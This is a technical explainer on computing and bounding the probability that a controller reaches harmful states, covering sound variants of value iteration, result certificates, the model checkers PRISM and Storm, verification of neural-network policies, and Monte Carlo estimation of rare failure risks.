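A linear program minimises or maximises a sum subject to linear inequalities. For the robot's Pmax, the program is:

minimise x(D) + x(H), subject to
x(D) ≥ 0.001
x(D) ≥ x(H)
x(H) ≥ 0.01 + 0.09 · x(D)

The inequalities require each value to be at least as high as the result of every action, and the minimisation finds the lowest values that satisfy them. The solution is 0.01099 for both. To calculate Pmin, the analyst reverses the inequalities and maximises.

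Policy iteration evaluates one policy at a time. Starting from the long route, it solves the linear equations and gets 0.001 for the depot and 0.01009 for the stairhead. To find Pmax, it then searches for an action with a higher value, switches the action at the depot to the stairs, and solves the equations again. Both values are now 0.01099, no action improves on them, and the method stops.

Linear programming has the best theoretical guarantee, because its running time grows only polynomially with the model's size. Policy iteration can take exponential time, and so can value iteration, which repeats the step-by-step calculation until the numbers barely change. But in practice, value iteration solved more problems than linear programming when Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, tested the methods on 80 problems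 with a limit of 15 minutes each. Plain value iteration in the program Storm solved 74 correctly but returned five wrong answers. Gurobi, a commercial solver and the best of the linear programming options, solved 47, and the free solver lp_solve solved 6.

### How value iteration stops too early

Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a set threshold, often 10⁻⁶. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), it is the most common method in probabilistic model checkers because it is fast and handles large models.

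Suppose a machine part is worn. Each second, it fails dangerously with probability d, a technician replaces it with probability d, and nothing happens with probability 1 − 2d. Failure and replacement are equally likely, so the reach probability is 0.5. If d is 10⁻⁷, the part stays worn for about two months on average. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is below the program's stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports a risk of 10⁻⁷, although the true risk is 0.5.

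Some programs compare the change with the current value rather than with a fixed number. In this example, such a program would run for about 910,000 rounds and stop at 0.083, a sixth of the true probability.

The errors arise because value iteration starts at zero and approaches the answer from below, so any error other than rounding makes the result too low. Underestimating a planner's chance of success is at least cautious, but underestimating the probability of harm makes a policy look safer than it is. Models with short time steps and rare failures are especially prone to this error, because their values barely change from one round to the next.

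*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) showed the problem in two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm. In a small example with a true value of 0.75, both programs returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497. Lowering the threshold reduced the error, but a user who didn't already know the answer could not tell when it was low enough. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) states that the threshold has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

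Methods that are exact in theory can fail too, because their software rounds numbers. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues built a family of models in which a player moves along one of two chains of n states. Each move has a 50% chance of sending the player back to the start, and at any point the player can instead jump straight to the end, with equal chances of winning and losing. The lowest and highest probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 2/3. With n = 20, or about 40 states, ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500. Gurobi, on its default settings, gave correct answers only up to n = 18 and returned about one half for both probabilities beyond that. Storm's exact mode, which calculates with fractions, gave the right answers but took longer.

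### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration solves the stopping problem by running the calculation twice, once with every undecided state starting at 0 and once with every undecided state starting at 1. The true value always lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close enough. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that two groups found this rule independently only about a decade earlier.

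| Rounds | Lower bound, depot, stair policy | Upper bound, depot, stair policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.00% | 10.00% |
| 4 | 1.09% | 1.90% |
| 6 | 1.098% | 1.171% |
| 8 | 1.099% | 1.105% |

The lower bound is the probability that the robot has already fallen. The upper bound adds the probability that it is still on its way, counting all those trips as falls. For the worn part, the upper bound is almost 1 after the first round, so the analyst can see that the calculation has hardly begun. With these bounds, calculating the answer to one part in a million takes about 66 million rounds. PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 rounds for Quatmann and Katoen's example.

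Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, gets tighter bounds from each round. After k rounds, let h(s) be the probability that a run from s has reached harm and u(s) the probability that it is still undecided. The fraction h(s)/(1 − u(s)) is the share of decided runs that ended in harm. For a fixed policy, the probability of reaching harm from any undecided state lies between the smallest and largest of these fractions. The worn part has only one undecided state, with h = d and u = 1 − 2d after one round, so that round gives the exact answer, d/2d = 0.5. For the stair policy, both fractions are 0.01/0.91 after two rounds, which is also exact.

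Across Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks, sound value iteration was about 20% faster on average. Small examples can make the gain look larger. In *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024), a small chain takes 682 rounds with two-sided bounds and one round with sound value iteration.

Hartmanns and Kaminski start with ordinary value iteration and then guess an upper bound slightly above the result. They test the guess with one more round, and if no value rises, the guess is an upper bound. For the stair policy, an analyst might guess 1.11% for both the depot and the stairhead. Another round leaves the depot at 1.11% and lowers the stairhead to 1.0999%, so the guess is valid. If the test fails, the program improves its lower bound and tries again. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies guessing to one state at a time. The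 program determines whether the guess is too high or too low and at least halves the interval for that state.

### Letting a second program check the answer

A sound method can still give wrong results if the software has bugs. In the tests by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, the three sound versions of value iteration returned no wrong results in Storm, but they returned 2, 13 and 12 in another model checker, mcsta. The researchers blame this at least partly on bugs in the code that merges end components.

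Chatterjee and colleagues therefore have the model checker output a certificate, a set of numbers from which a much simpler program can confirm the result. To certify an upper bound, the model checker lists a claimed value for every state, and the second program checks that one more round would not raise any of them. Suppose the claim is that Pmax is at most 1.1% at both the depot and the stairhead. The check takes three comparisons:

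- Long route from the depot: 0.001 ≤ 0.011
- Stairs from the depot: 0.011 ≤ 0.011
- Crossing from the stairhead: 0.01 + 0.09 · 0.011 = 0.01099 ≤ 0.011

All three hold, so no policy can have a higher risk. This is because value iteration starts at zero, below the claimed values, and a round never changes which of two sets of values is higher. Its values therefore never exceed the claimed ones.

Lower bounds on Pmax need more evidence than upper bounds. If the robot can wait at the depot, someone could claim that Pmax there is at least 30%. Waiting leads back to the depot, which supposedly has a value of 30%, so the claim is circular. Chatterjee and colleagues rule out such claims by requiring a distance to harm for each state with a positive value. An action that justifies the value must also be able to bring the system closer to harm. Waiting can't do this, so it doesn't support the claim.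 An analyst who wants to show that a system is safe enough needs only an upper bound.

Rounding can invalidate a certificate, because a value that is wrong in the last decimal place may rise when it should stay level. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce the problem by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and their checker uses exact fractions. They also proved the checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. With a limit of 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, they solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. Calculating a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time for models with more than 10 million. Checking was quicker, usually taking under 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states.

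A valid certificate shows that the result fits the table of transitions. It doesn't show that the table was built correctly from the analyst's written model, a step Chatterjee and colleagues left unverified. Their certificates helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) extend certificates to several requirements at once, including ones about endless runs, such as returning to a charger again and again. They also look for a witness, a small part of the model that still proves the result. For example, the path from the depot to the stairhead to the fall is enough to show that the stair policy causes a fall on at least 1% of trips. A designer can learn more from that path than from the probability alone.

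### Why a discounted value is not a reach probability

Many planning and learning programs multiply rewards by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If harm has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, a run that reaches harm after T steps counts as only γᵀ. The resulting value is the probability of reaching harm in a different system from the one modelled, where every step has an extra chance of 1 − γ of ending the run harmlessly.

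A discount factor of γ = 0.99 barely changes the result for the stair policy, lowering it from 1.10% to 1.07%. For the worn part, the same discount factor lowers the result from 50% to about 0.001%, and even γ = 0.999999 gives only 8.3%.

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies by safety. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of causing harm on the first step and is safe afterwards, while another is certain to cause harm after 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 0.0099 for the first policy and about 0.00004 for the second, so the second looks more than 200 times safer even though it always ends in harm.

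Discounting is useful in other settings because every round of value iteration then shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the equations have one solution and the program can calculate when to stop. For any fixed discount factor, value iteration also runs in polynomial time. An analyst who wants the probability of harm can't discount and has to give up these advantages, as Geibel and Wysotzki did.

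### PRISM, Storm and the size of the model

A probabilistic model checker builds the transition table from a written description and then solves the equations. Marta Kwiatkowska's group developed PRISM at the University of Birmingham and later at Oxford. In PRISM's language, the robot takes only a few lines:

```
mdp
module robot
  // 0 = depot, 1 = stairhead, 2 = goal, 3 = fall
  s : [0..3] init 0;
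  [long]   s=0 -> 0.999:(s'=2) + 0.001:(s'=3);
  [stairs] s=0 -> (s'=1);
  [cross]  s=1 -> 0.90:(s'=2) + 0.01:(s'=3) + 0.09:(s'=0);
  [end]    s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "fall" = s=3;
```

Each command consists of a condition, an arrow and the possible results with their probabilities. The queries Pmin=? [F "fall"] and Pmax=? [F "fall"] return 0.1% and 1.1%. To analyse the stair policy alone, the user deletes the line for the long route.

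Storm, a newer program, also reads PRISM's language. In *A storm is Coming* (2017), Storm solved 361 of 380 tasks from PRISM's own benchmark suite, and PRISM solved 346. However, PRISM tended to be faster on large models of one type, in which time runs continuously.

A model with a short description can require a huge table. Suppose a more realistic robot has 10,000 possible positions, 8 headings, 10 battery levels and 5 speeds, which combine into 4 million states. Two such robots in the same building have 16 trillion joint states, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 128 terabytes. This growth in the number of states, called state explosion, is the main limit on exact calculation.

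PRISM and Storm can store a model in two ways. A sparse matrix lists only the transitions with a probability above zero. A multi-terminal binary decision diagram stores the transition probabilities as a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and keeps only one copy of identical branches. For example, if the battery drains at the same rate everywhere in the building, the diagram may need to store that rule only once. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm (Extended Abstract)* (2016) recommends sparse matrices for small and moderate models, and says that diagrams can represent gigantic ones.

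Diagrams work well only when the model has a regular structure. The reach probabilities often differ from state to state, which leaves few identical branches to share. PRISM's hybrid mode therefore keeps the transitions in a diagram and the current probabilities in an ordinary list. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) lists this mode as PRISM's default at the time. The list still needs one entry per state, so hybrid mode cannot handle the two-robot model, with its 16 trillion states, either.

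In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), the sparse mode supported all 96 test problems and solved 73 of them, more than either alternative. Several others could be solved only with decision diagrams. Sound bounds often required negligible extra computation, while exact fractions required a fairly large amount. An analyst has little reason to leave sound bounds off, since results without them can be very wrong.

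A model checker can also shrink the table by merging states that behave identically. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues found that finding these states took more time than merging them saved on almost all of their 80 problems. But merging states that are certain to lead to the same later state cut the running time considerably on many problems.

### Searching only part of the model

Planning researchers use the name MaxProb for the highest probability with which any policy can reach a goal. When the goal is a harmful state, MaxProb is Pmax. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) gives the example of simulated attacks on a computer network. The attacker's goal is to reach a server with customer data, and the owner wants to know whether any attack has more than a 1% chance of success.

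Their programs build the model gradually from the starting state. Each unexamined state gets a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. The programs repeatedly pick a promising policy, examine a new state that it can reach, and update the bounds of the states before it. They can ignore an action, and everything reachable only through it, once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.

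Checking whether the risk is above or below a limit often takes less work than calculating its exact value. In the table of bounds for the stair policy, two rounds are enough to show that the risk exceeds 0.5%, and four are enough to show that it is below 2%. Steinmetz and colleagues found that stopping as soon as the bounds settle the question raised the share of problems solved by 7% to 8% at the two limits they report.

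On their 1,089 test problems, search raised the share solved by 9% compared with value iteration, and by 12% when the program could also recognise states from which the goal was unreachable. As with the waiting robot, cycles caused trouble because a state that leads back to itself can keep an upper bound of 1 forever. An existing method removed such traps between searches by examining every action that still seemed optimal. Steinmetz and colleagues examined only the actions in the current policy, which raised their success rate on problems with cycles by 32%. In *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning* (2016), the same researchers report that value iteration failed only when it could not build the whole model, so the obstacle was memory and construction time rather than solving the equations.

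For harmful states, it is easier to find danger by search than to rule it out. A single policy with a 2% chance of harm shows that Pmax exceeds 1%, and the program may find one after examining a small part of the model. To show that Pmax is below 1%, the program has to bring the upper bound below 1% for every policy. It counts unexamined states as certain harm unless it can prove otherwise, so the proof fails if any policy has more than a 1% chance of reaching such a state.

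## Bounding the probability for neural-network policies

The owner of a robot needs a bound for the policy that the robot actually follows, and this can be far below Pmax. If the policy is a table, the analyst can look up the action in every state and solve the equations for the induced Markov chain. But many policies are now neural networks, which take the numbers that describe a state, pass them through layers of weighted sums and return a score for each action. Reinforcement learning sets the weights through trial, error and reward. The network gives an action for any state, but nobody has a list of its choices, and no list could cover them all when position and speed vary continuously.

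### One decision or the whole run

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates methods that check one decision of a trained network from methods that check a whole run. To check one decision, the analyst specifies a set of inputs and the actions that would be unsafe for those inputs. A program then searches the set for an input that makes the network pick one of those actions. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a given error of the true one.

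These "step-wise" checks don't need a model of the environment and have the most mature tools. To check a whole run, a program must combine the network with a model of how the environment responds to each action. Only three of the tools in the survey's main table do this.

A network can pass a check on every single decision and still be certain to cause harm. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. The analyst checks that the network always brakes when a wall is less than 5 metres away. The network passes, starts to brake at 5 metres and hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. It should brake at 10 metres, but the analyst can only find that distance by working out what happens after the decision. Checking each decision separately can also be too strict, because it may reject a network for an unsafe choice in a state the policy never reaches.

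A limit on the risk of each step bounds the probability that the policy reaches a harmful state, but risk accumulates over steps, so the bound is often useless for long runs.

### Building only the states that the policy can reach

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a program of the same name that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm. The analyst writes the decision model in PRISM's language and supplies the network as it is. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, sets out the algorithm:

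1. Start at the initial state.
2. If the state is already in the chain, or has no bearing on the property, skip it.
3. Otherwise, add the state and its labels to the chain and query the network for its action there.
4. Look up this action in the decision model. Add a transition to every next state that has a probability above zero.
5. Apply steps 2 to 4 to each of those next states, until none remain.
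6. Pass the chain to Storm, which calculates the reach probability.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy is a network that chooses the stairs at the depot. The program adds the depot to the chain, queries the network and adds the stairhead. It then adds the goal and the fall, which are two of the three outcomes of crossing the stairs. The third outcome leads back to the depot, which is already in the chain. The program never adds the long route. Storm solves the same equations as before and returns 1.1%.

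The program needs no access to the network's weights, so the network can have any design. In one test by Gross and colleagues, an agent crosses a frozen lake and moves as intended only a third of the time. When a trained network controlled the agent, it had an 18% probability of falling into the water, always from the same square.

The chain can be much smaller than the full decision model, depending on the problem. The following figures are from Gross and colleagues, who used a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

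| Problem | States, full model | States, chain | Building the chain | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds | under a second |
| James Bond video game, 15 steps | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 minutes | under a second |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes | failed |

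The taxi's policy uses only a few routes, so the chain built from it leaves out most of the model. In the obstacle problem on the 10 × 10 grid, the policy rules out no states, so the chain has one for every way of placing the agent and two obstacles on the 100 squares. Storm ran out of memory on the full model, but the policy cuts the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough to make the problem solvable. Most of the computing time is spent building the chain.

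The algorithm assumes that the network returns one action per state. Some networks return probabilities and choose at random, and the chain then has to include the results of every action with a probability above zero. Suppose that each time the robot is at the depot, its network picks the stairs with probability 0.4. The reach probability x from the depot satisfies

x = 0.6 · 0.001 + 0.4 · (0.01 + 0.09x),

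so x is about 0.48%. An analyst who recorded only the most likely action would analyse the long route and report 0.1%, nearly five times too low. Networks of this type usually give every action at least a tiny probability, so the chain may have as many states as the full model. Leaving out the unlikely actions makes it smaller, but those may be the actions that lead to harm.

COOL-MC can also analyse a policy that allows several actions in a state without giving their probabilities. Gross and colleagues used this for a taxi without an exact fuel gauge. If the taxi cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the program allows any action that the network would choose at any of those levels. The result is a smaller decision model instead of a chain. Its Pmin and Pmax are the best and worst cases.

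According to Gross, the states and actions must also be discrete, and the policy must be memoryless unless the analyst adds the relevant history to the state, as with the robot's failure counter. Rounding a robot's speed to the nearest tenth of a metre per second makes it discrete, but the result is then exact only for the rounded model.

### Grouping continuous states into boxes

An alternative to rounding is to group states and calculate a bound that holds for every state in the group. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group them into boxes, which give each variable a range, such as a distance between 1 and 2 metres. Their method needs a model of the environment in which each action has one known result. The randomness comes from faults, such as the controller carrying out an action twice by mistake, which had a probability of 0.2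 in their tests.

The program first splits a box into pieces in which the network always picks the same action. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over each piece. If the bounds show that the network picks a given action everywhere in the piece or nowhere in it, the piece is finished. Otherwise, the program cuts the piece in half and repeats the check on each half. For each finished piece, it then calculates a box that contains every possible next state under the normal action, and another such box for each fault. It repeats the whole process on the new boxes up to the horizon. A box counts as harmful if any point in it is harmful.

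The boxes form a decision model with a finite number of states. Its "actions" are the pieces of each box, because the piece that contains the true state is unknown. Pmax in this model is the probability of reaching a harmful state when the worst piece is chosen every time, so it is an upper bound on the real probability.

Suppose a robot is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres from the top of the stairs, and any distance under 0.5 metres counts as harmful. The network moves the robot half a metre forward if the distance is above 1.4 metres and has it wait otherwise. From the piece between 1.4 and 2.0 metres, a doubled action leaves the robot between 0.4 and 1.0 metres from the stairs. Part of that range is harmful, so the program treats all of it as harmful and gets a risk of 20% for one step. Only starting distances between 1.4 and 1.5 metres carry this risk, so splitting the piece at 1.5 metres lowers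 the bound to zero for the farther part and leaves it at 20% for the nearer part.

Bacci and Parker tested the method on two standard control problems, keeping a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The analysis looked 7 steps ahead, whereas the networks had trained on runs of up to 1,000 steps. Analyzing the pendulum took about 50 minutes and required about 225,000 abstract states after 50 rounds of splitting. Analyzing the cart took about 30 minutes. Overestimates accumulate because each new box includes some states that the system cannot reach, and the next box is calculated from every state in the previous one.

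In 2022 the same researchers extended the approach to networks that choose actions at random. Gross and colleagues point out that the extended approach can handle only certain networks because of its optimisation method.

### Grouping states by conditions

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) calculates bounds for an unlimited horizon. Its models have whole-number variables with fixed ranges. The method groups states that satisfy exactly the same predicates, which are conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. Ten predicates produce at most 1,024 groups, however many states the model has.

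The program adds a transition between groups if at least one state in the first group allows it and the network picks the corresponding action there. The grouped model therefore includes everything the policy can do, and usually some things it can't. Its highest probability of harm, across all possible starting states and all outcomes of events for which the model gives alternatives but no probabilities, is an upper bound on the real one.

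The program adds predicates only as it needs them. To test whether the risk is at most a limit p, it works as follows:

1. Start with a single predicate, which separates harmful states from the rest.
2. Build the grouped model and find its highest probability of harm, using the MaxProb search of Steinmetz and colleagues.
3. If the probability is at most p, stop. The policy meets the limit.
4. Otherwise, collect paths to harm, the most likely first, until their total probability exceeds p.
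5. Check whether the policy can really produce these paths. If it can, stop. The policy breaks the limit.
6. If it can't, add a predicate that separates the states the program had wrongly grouped together, and return to step 2.

The number of states is finite, so the loop always ends in principle. In practice, most of the difficulty lies in step 5, where a false alarm can have four causes:

- A path is impossible under any policy, because its steps rely on different states in the same group.
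- A path is possible in the system, but the network would choose another action somewhere along it.
- Each path is possible, but no single starting state allows enough of them to exceed the limit.
- One starting state would allow enough of them if the network chose differently, but not with the choices it actually makes.

For example, suppose the limit is 5% and the grouped model has two paths to a fall, each with a probability of 3%. The first is possible only if the battery is nearly empty at the start, and the second only if it is full. The total of 6% looks like a violation, but no trip has a risk above 3%. A predicate that separates low from high battery levels removes the false alarm.

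The program can also search for the probability itself by changing the limit step by step, which gives a lower and an upper bound. Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of a problem and a network, allowing up to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. The problems were stacking blocks, a sliding-tile puzzle and transporting packages. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. The program brought the bounds to within 5 percentage points of each other for 16 of the 32 combinations.

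| Problem | Neurons per layer | Bounds on the probability of harm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 37% to 41% | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 25% to 27% | 33 seconds |
| 4 blocks, impossible actions filtered out | 32 | 19% to 100% | unfinished |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 17% to 19% | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 27% to 30% | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 95% to 100% | 8.7 hours |
| Transport | 16 | 10% to 100% | unfinished |

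When the program did not finish, it still returned the bounds it had reached. Five of these intervals were narrower than 30 percentage points, but ten remained at 10% to 100%, including all four transport cases. Filtering out impossible actions makes a network easier to train but harder to analyse. The analysis finished for only four of the 13 networks with such a filter.

These results provide little evidence about policies with a low risk. In ten of the 16 finished cases, the probability of harm was at least 95%, and the lowest upper bound in the other six was 19%. As in the search for Pmax, finding danger is easier than ruling it out, so confirming a risk of 1% would take much more work. An interval five points wide also couldn't distinguish the risk of the robot's stairs from that of its long route, although Vinzent and colleagues report similar run times with an interval of one point.

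Testing the risk against a single limit can be faster than narrowing it to a small range. For one network on the 4-block problem, it took 399 seconds to show that the risk was below 50%, and 1,145 seconds to find that it was between 27% and 28%.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, by writing the network into the model as a series of calculations. All of them ran out of time or memory on every case except one, which Storm solved in 180 seconds and the predicate method solved in less than 80. The comparison doesn't include a program such as COOL-MC, which keeps the network outside the model and queries it.

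### Certificates: one function instead of many states

The third approach avoids following runs at all. The analyst looks for a function V that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every harmful state
- Σₛ′ Pπ(s′ | s) · V(s′) ≤ V(s) in every other state

Under the third condition, the expected value of V after the next step is never higher than its current value. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and V is a supermartingale certificate. If V meets all three conditions, the reach probability from any state s is at most V(s).

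The proof treats each run as stopping when it enters a harmful state. The expected value of V after k steps then can't exceed its starting value, V(s). Since V is at least 1 for every run that has reached harm by then and at least 0 for every other run, the probability of reaching harm within k steps is at most V(s). This holds for every k, so it also holds for an unlimited horizon.

The upper-bound certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues work the same way for finite models. The robot's certificate assigns 0.011 to the depot and the stairhead, 0 to the goal and 1 to the fall. It meets all three conditions under the stair policy, so the risk is at most 1.1%. With 0.0109 in place of 0.011, the check fails because the expected value after a crossing would be 0.01098, which is higher than 0.0109. A value of 0.02 passes, but it proves only that the risk is at most 2%.

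Certificates are most useful when a model has infinitely many states, because one formula can cover all of them. Suppose a robot falls when its tilt exceeds 45 degrees, and each second its tilt is multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1.9, with an average of 0.95. The function V = tilt/45 is never negative, is above 1 after a fall, and shrinks by 5% a second on average. The probability of ever falling is therefore at most V's starting value, which is 0.5/45, or 1.1%, for a tilt of half a degree. The analyst doesn't have to divide the possible tilts into boxes or limit how long the robot runs.

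### Finding a certificate

Checking a formula like tilt/45 is easy, but finding one for a robot controlled by a neural network is difficult. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes deriving certificates by hand as challenging, especially for neural-network policies. Programs can search for certificates in two ways.

One way is to fix the form of the function, for example as a polynomial, and let a solver find coefficients that meet the conditions. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) does this for models with unknown parameters by making V depend on those parameters. Suppose nobody knows the probability u that the robot falls during a crossing, but a crossing returns it to the depot 9% of the time. Let V be 1.1u at the depot and the stairhead. The expected value of V after a crossing is u + 0.09 · 1.1u = 1.099u, which is below 1.1u, so the risk of a trip is at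 most 1.1u whatever u is. Mallik and Žikelić tested their method on random walks, in which a point moves along a line by random amounts. The method requires models that consist of polynomials.

The other way is to train a second neural network as the certificate. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) run two programs in a loop, a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the certificate until it seems to meet the conditions at a sample of states. The verifier then tries to prove the conditions for every state. If it finds a state where they fail, it returns that state to the learner as a counterexample.

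The verifier can't check infinitely many states, so it divides them into small cells. It checks the centre of each cell and requires the expected value to fall by more than a safety margin. The margin must cover the largest possible change within the cell, so it depends on the cell's size and how steep the certificate is. If a check fails only because of the margin, the verifier divides the cell further.

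Proving a lower risk requires a steeper certificate. Badings and colleagues use the same rule as before on a different scale, setting V to at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in harmful states, where ρ is the required probability of reaching the goal without harm. If ρ is 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the harmful ones. If the certificate represents the logarithm of V instead, it only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. In an example with ρ at 99.99%, using the logarithm meant the cells could be more than 60 times as wide in every dimension, so a model with two variables would need about 3,600 times fewer cells.

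The verifier also needs an upper limit on the steepness of both networks. Calculating the exact steepness is intractable, so programs use estimates that are certain to be high enough but may be much too high. Badings and colleagues developed a tighter estimate, which lowered the limit from 10 to 4 in a small example. With both improvements, they proved probabilities of up to 99.9999% that a policy reaches its goal without first reaching a harmful state. At that level, at most one run in a million would be expected to reach a harmful state before the goal.

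This risk is much lower than any in the predicate experiments, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The learner may change the policy as well as the certificate, so the final proof applies to a policy that has been altered to make it provable. A designer who wants a safe controller may prefer this, but an analyst who has to report the risk of a controller already in use would need to keep the policy fixed, and the search might then fail.

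More recent work covers more kinds of systems and ways of learning. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains certificates and controllers for continuous-time systems. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equation for a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without harm. A program can learn this bound by interacting with an environment it has no model of.

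*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a suitable reward, a simple subtraction turns the discounted value that reinforcement learning already calculates for a policy into a certificate. The result covers only requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, so it could not certify a risk of 1.1%. The experiments used small grids.

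*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that, when the transition probabilities are unknown, no finite set of samples can in general certify that a policy is certain to reach its goal, because a rare transition to a dead end may not have occurred yet. Certification becomes possible if the analyst knows a positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, since enough samples will then almost certainly reveal every transition.

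### Choosing a method

| Method | What the analyst needs | What the method gives | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| COOL-MC | Discrete states and actions, memoryless policy | The reach probability in the model | About 1.8 million states |
| Boxes | Continuous states, discrete actions, known environment and fault probabilities | An upper bound for a limited horizon | 7 steps |
| Predicates | Whole-number variables, linear conditions, a small network | Lower and upper bounds for an unlimited horizon | Two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons |
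| Neural certificates | Continuous states, known noise, limits on steepness | An upper bound on harm before the goal | One harmful run in a million |

Run times cannot be compared across the papers because each group used its own problems. Marzari and colleagues note that no standard benchmarks exist for checking whole runs.

For a robot with a few hundred thousand discrete states, COOL-MC is the first method to try, because it gives a single probability and needs no assumptions about the network's design. If the chain doesn't fit in memory, the predicate method may still give useful bounds. It is also the only one of the other three that can prove a policy unsafe, because it calculates a lower bound as well as an upper one. A failed search for a certificate doesn't prove a policy unsafe, because the cells may be too large or the learner may have missed a certificate that exists.

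Neural certificates suit robots with only a few continuous variables, because the grid used to check them grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 cells per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. Dividing only the cells that fail the check helps, but a policy that takes camera images as input has thousands of variables, far too many for a plain grid.

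Networks with memory are a problem for every method in the table. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so the same sensor reading can lead to different actions. The analyst could add the internal state to the model, but that state is usually many continuous numbers. Programs that use ranges for these numbers also include combinations that no real history could produce, which leads to false alarms. Marzari and colleagues also regard transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as an open problem. Transformers work on histories of varying length, and their calculations don't have the piecewise-linear form that many verification tools rely on.

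## Estimating the probability by simulation

Calculating or bounding the probability that a policy reaches a harmful state is difficult when the policy network has memory, the inputs are camera images, or the state space is huge. An analyst can still estimate the probability by running the policy in a simulator many times and counting how often it reaches a harmful state. The simulator only has to produce one next state at a time, so the analyst does not need a table of transitions or access to the network's weights. The estimate's margin of error depends on the number of runs and the rarity of the harm, but not on the number of states.

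### Counting failures

Statisticians call this plain Monte Carlo simulation. If h of n independent runs reach a harmful state, the estimate is h/n. When the true probability is p, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) as a fraction of p is

√((1 − p)/(n · p)).

To bring this down to 10%, the analyst needs 100 · (1 − p)/p runs, enough to produce about 100 failures.

If each run has probability p of failing, the chance that n runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a risk of one in a million, this drops to 5% after about 3 million runs, so an analyst who sees no failures in that many runs can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million. In general, showing that the risk is below p at this confidence level takes about 3/p runs without a failure.

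| Risk per run | Runs for a 10% standard error | Failure-free runs to claim a lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (stair policy) | 9,000 | 270 |
| 0.1% (long route) | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| One in a million | 100 million | 3 million |

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for k failures in M runs. The upper limit on the risk is the largest value at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of at least 5%. With one failure instead of none, claiming a risk of less than one in a million requires about 4.7 million runs. The analyst has to fix the number of runs in advance and restart the count if the developers change the policy after a failure.

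*Policy Validation*, a 2022 textbook chapter, shows that an estimate based on few failures is imprecise. In 10,000 simulated encounters between two aircraft, an optimal collision-avoidance policy had three collisions. The estimated collision probability is 0.03%, with a standard error more than half that size. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from −0.004% to 0.064%, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The exact binomial method is better suited to so few failures and gives roughly 0.006% to 0.09%, with the upper limit about fourteen times the lower.

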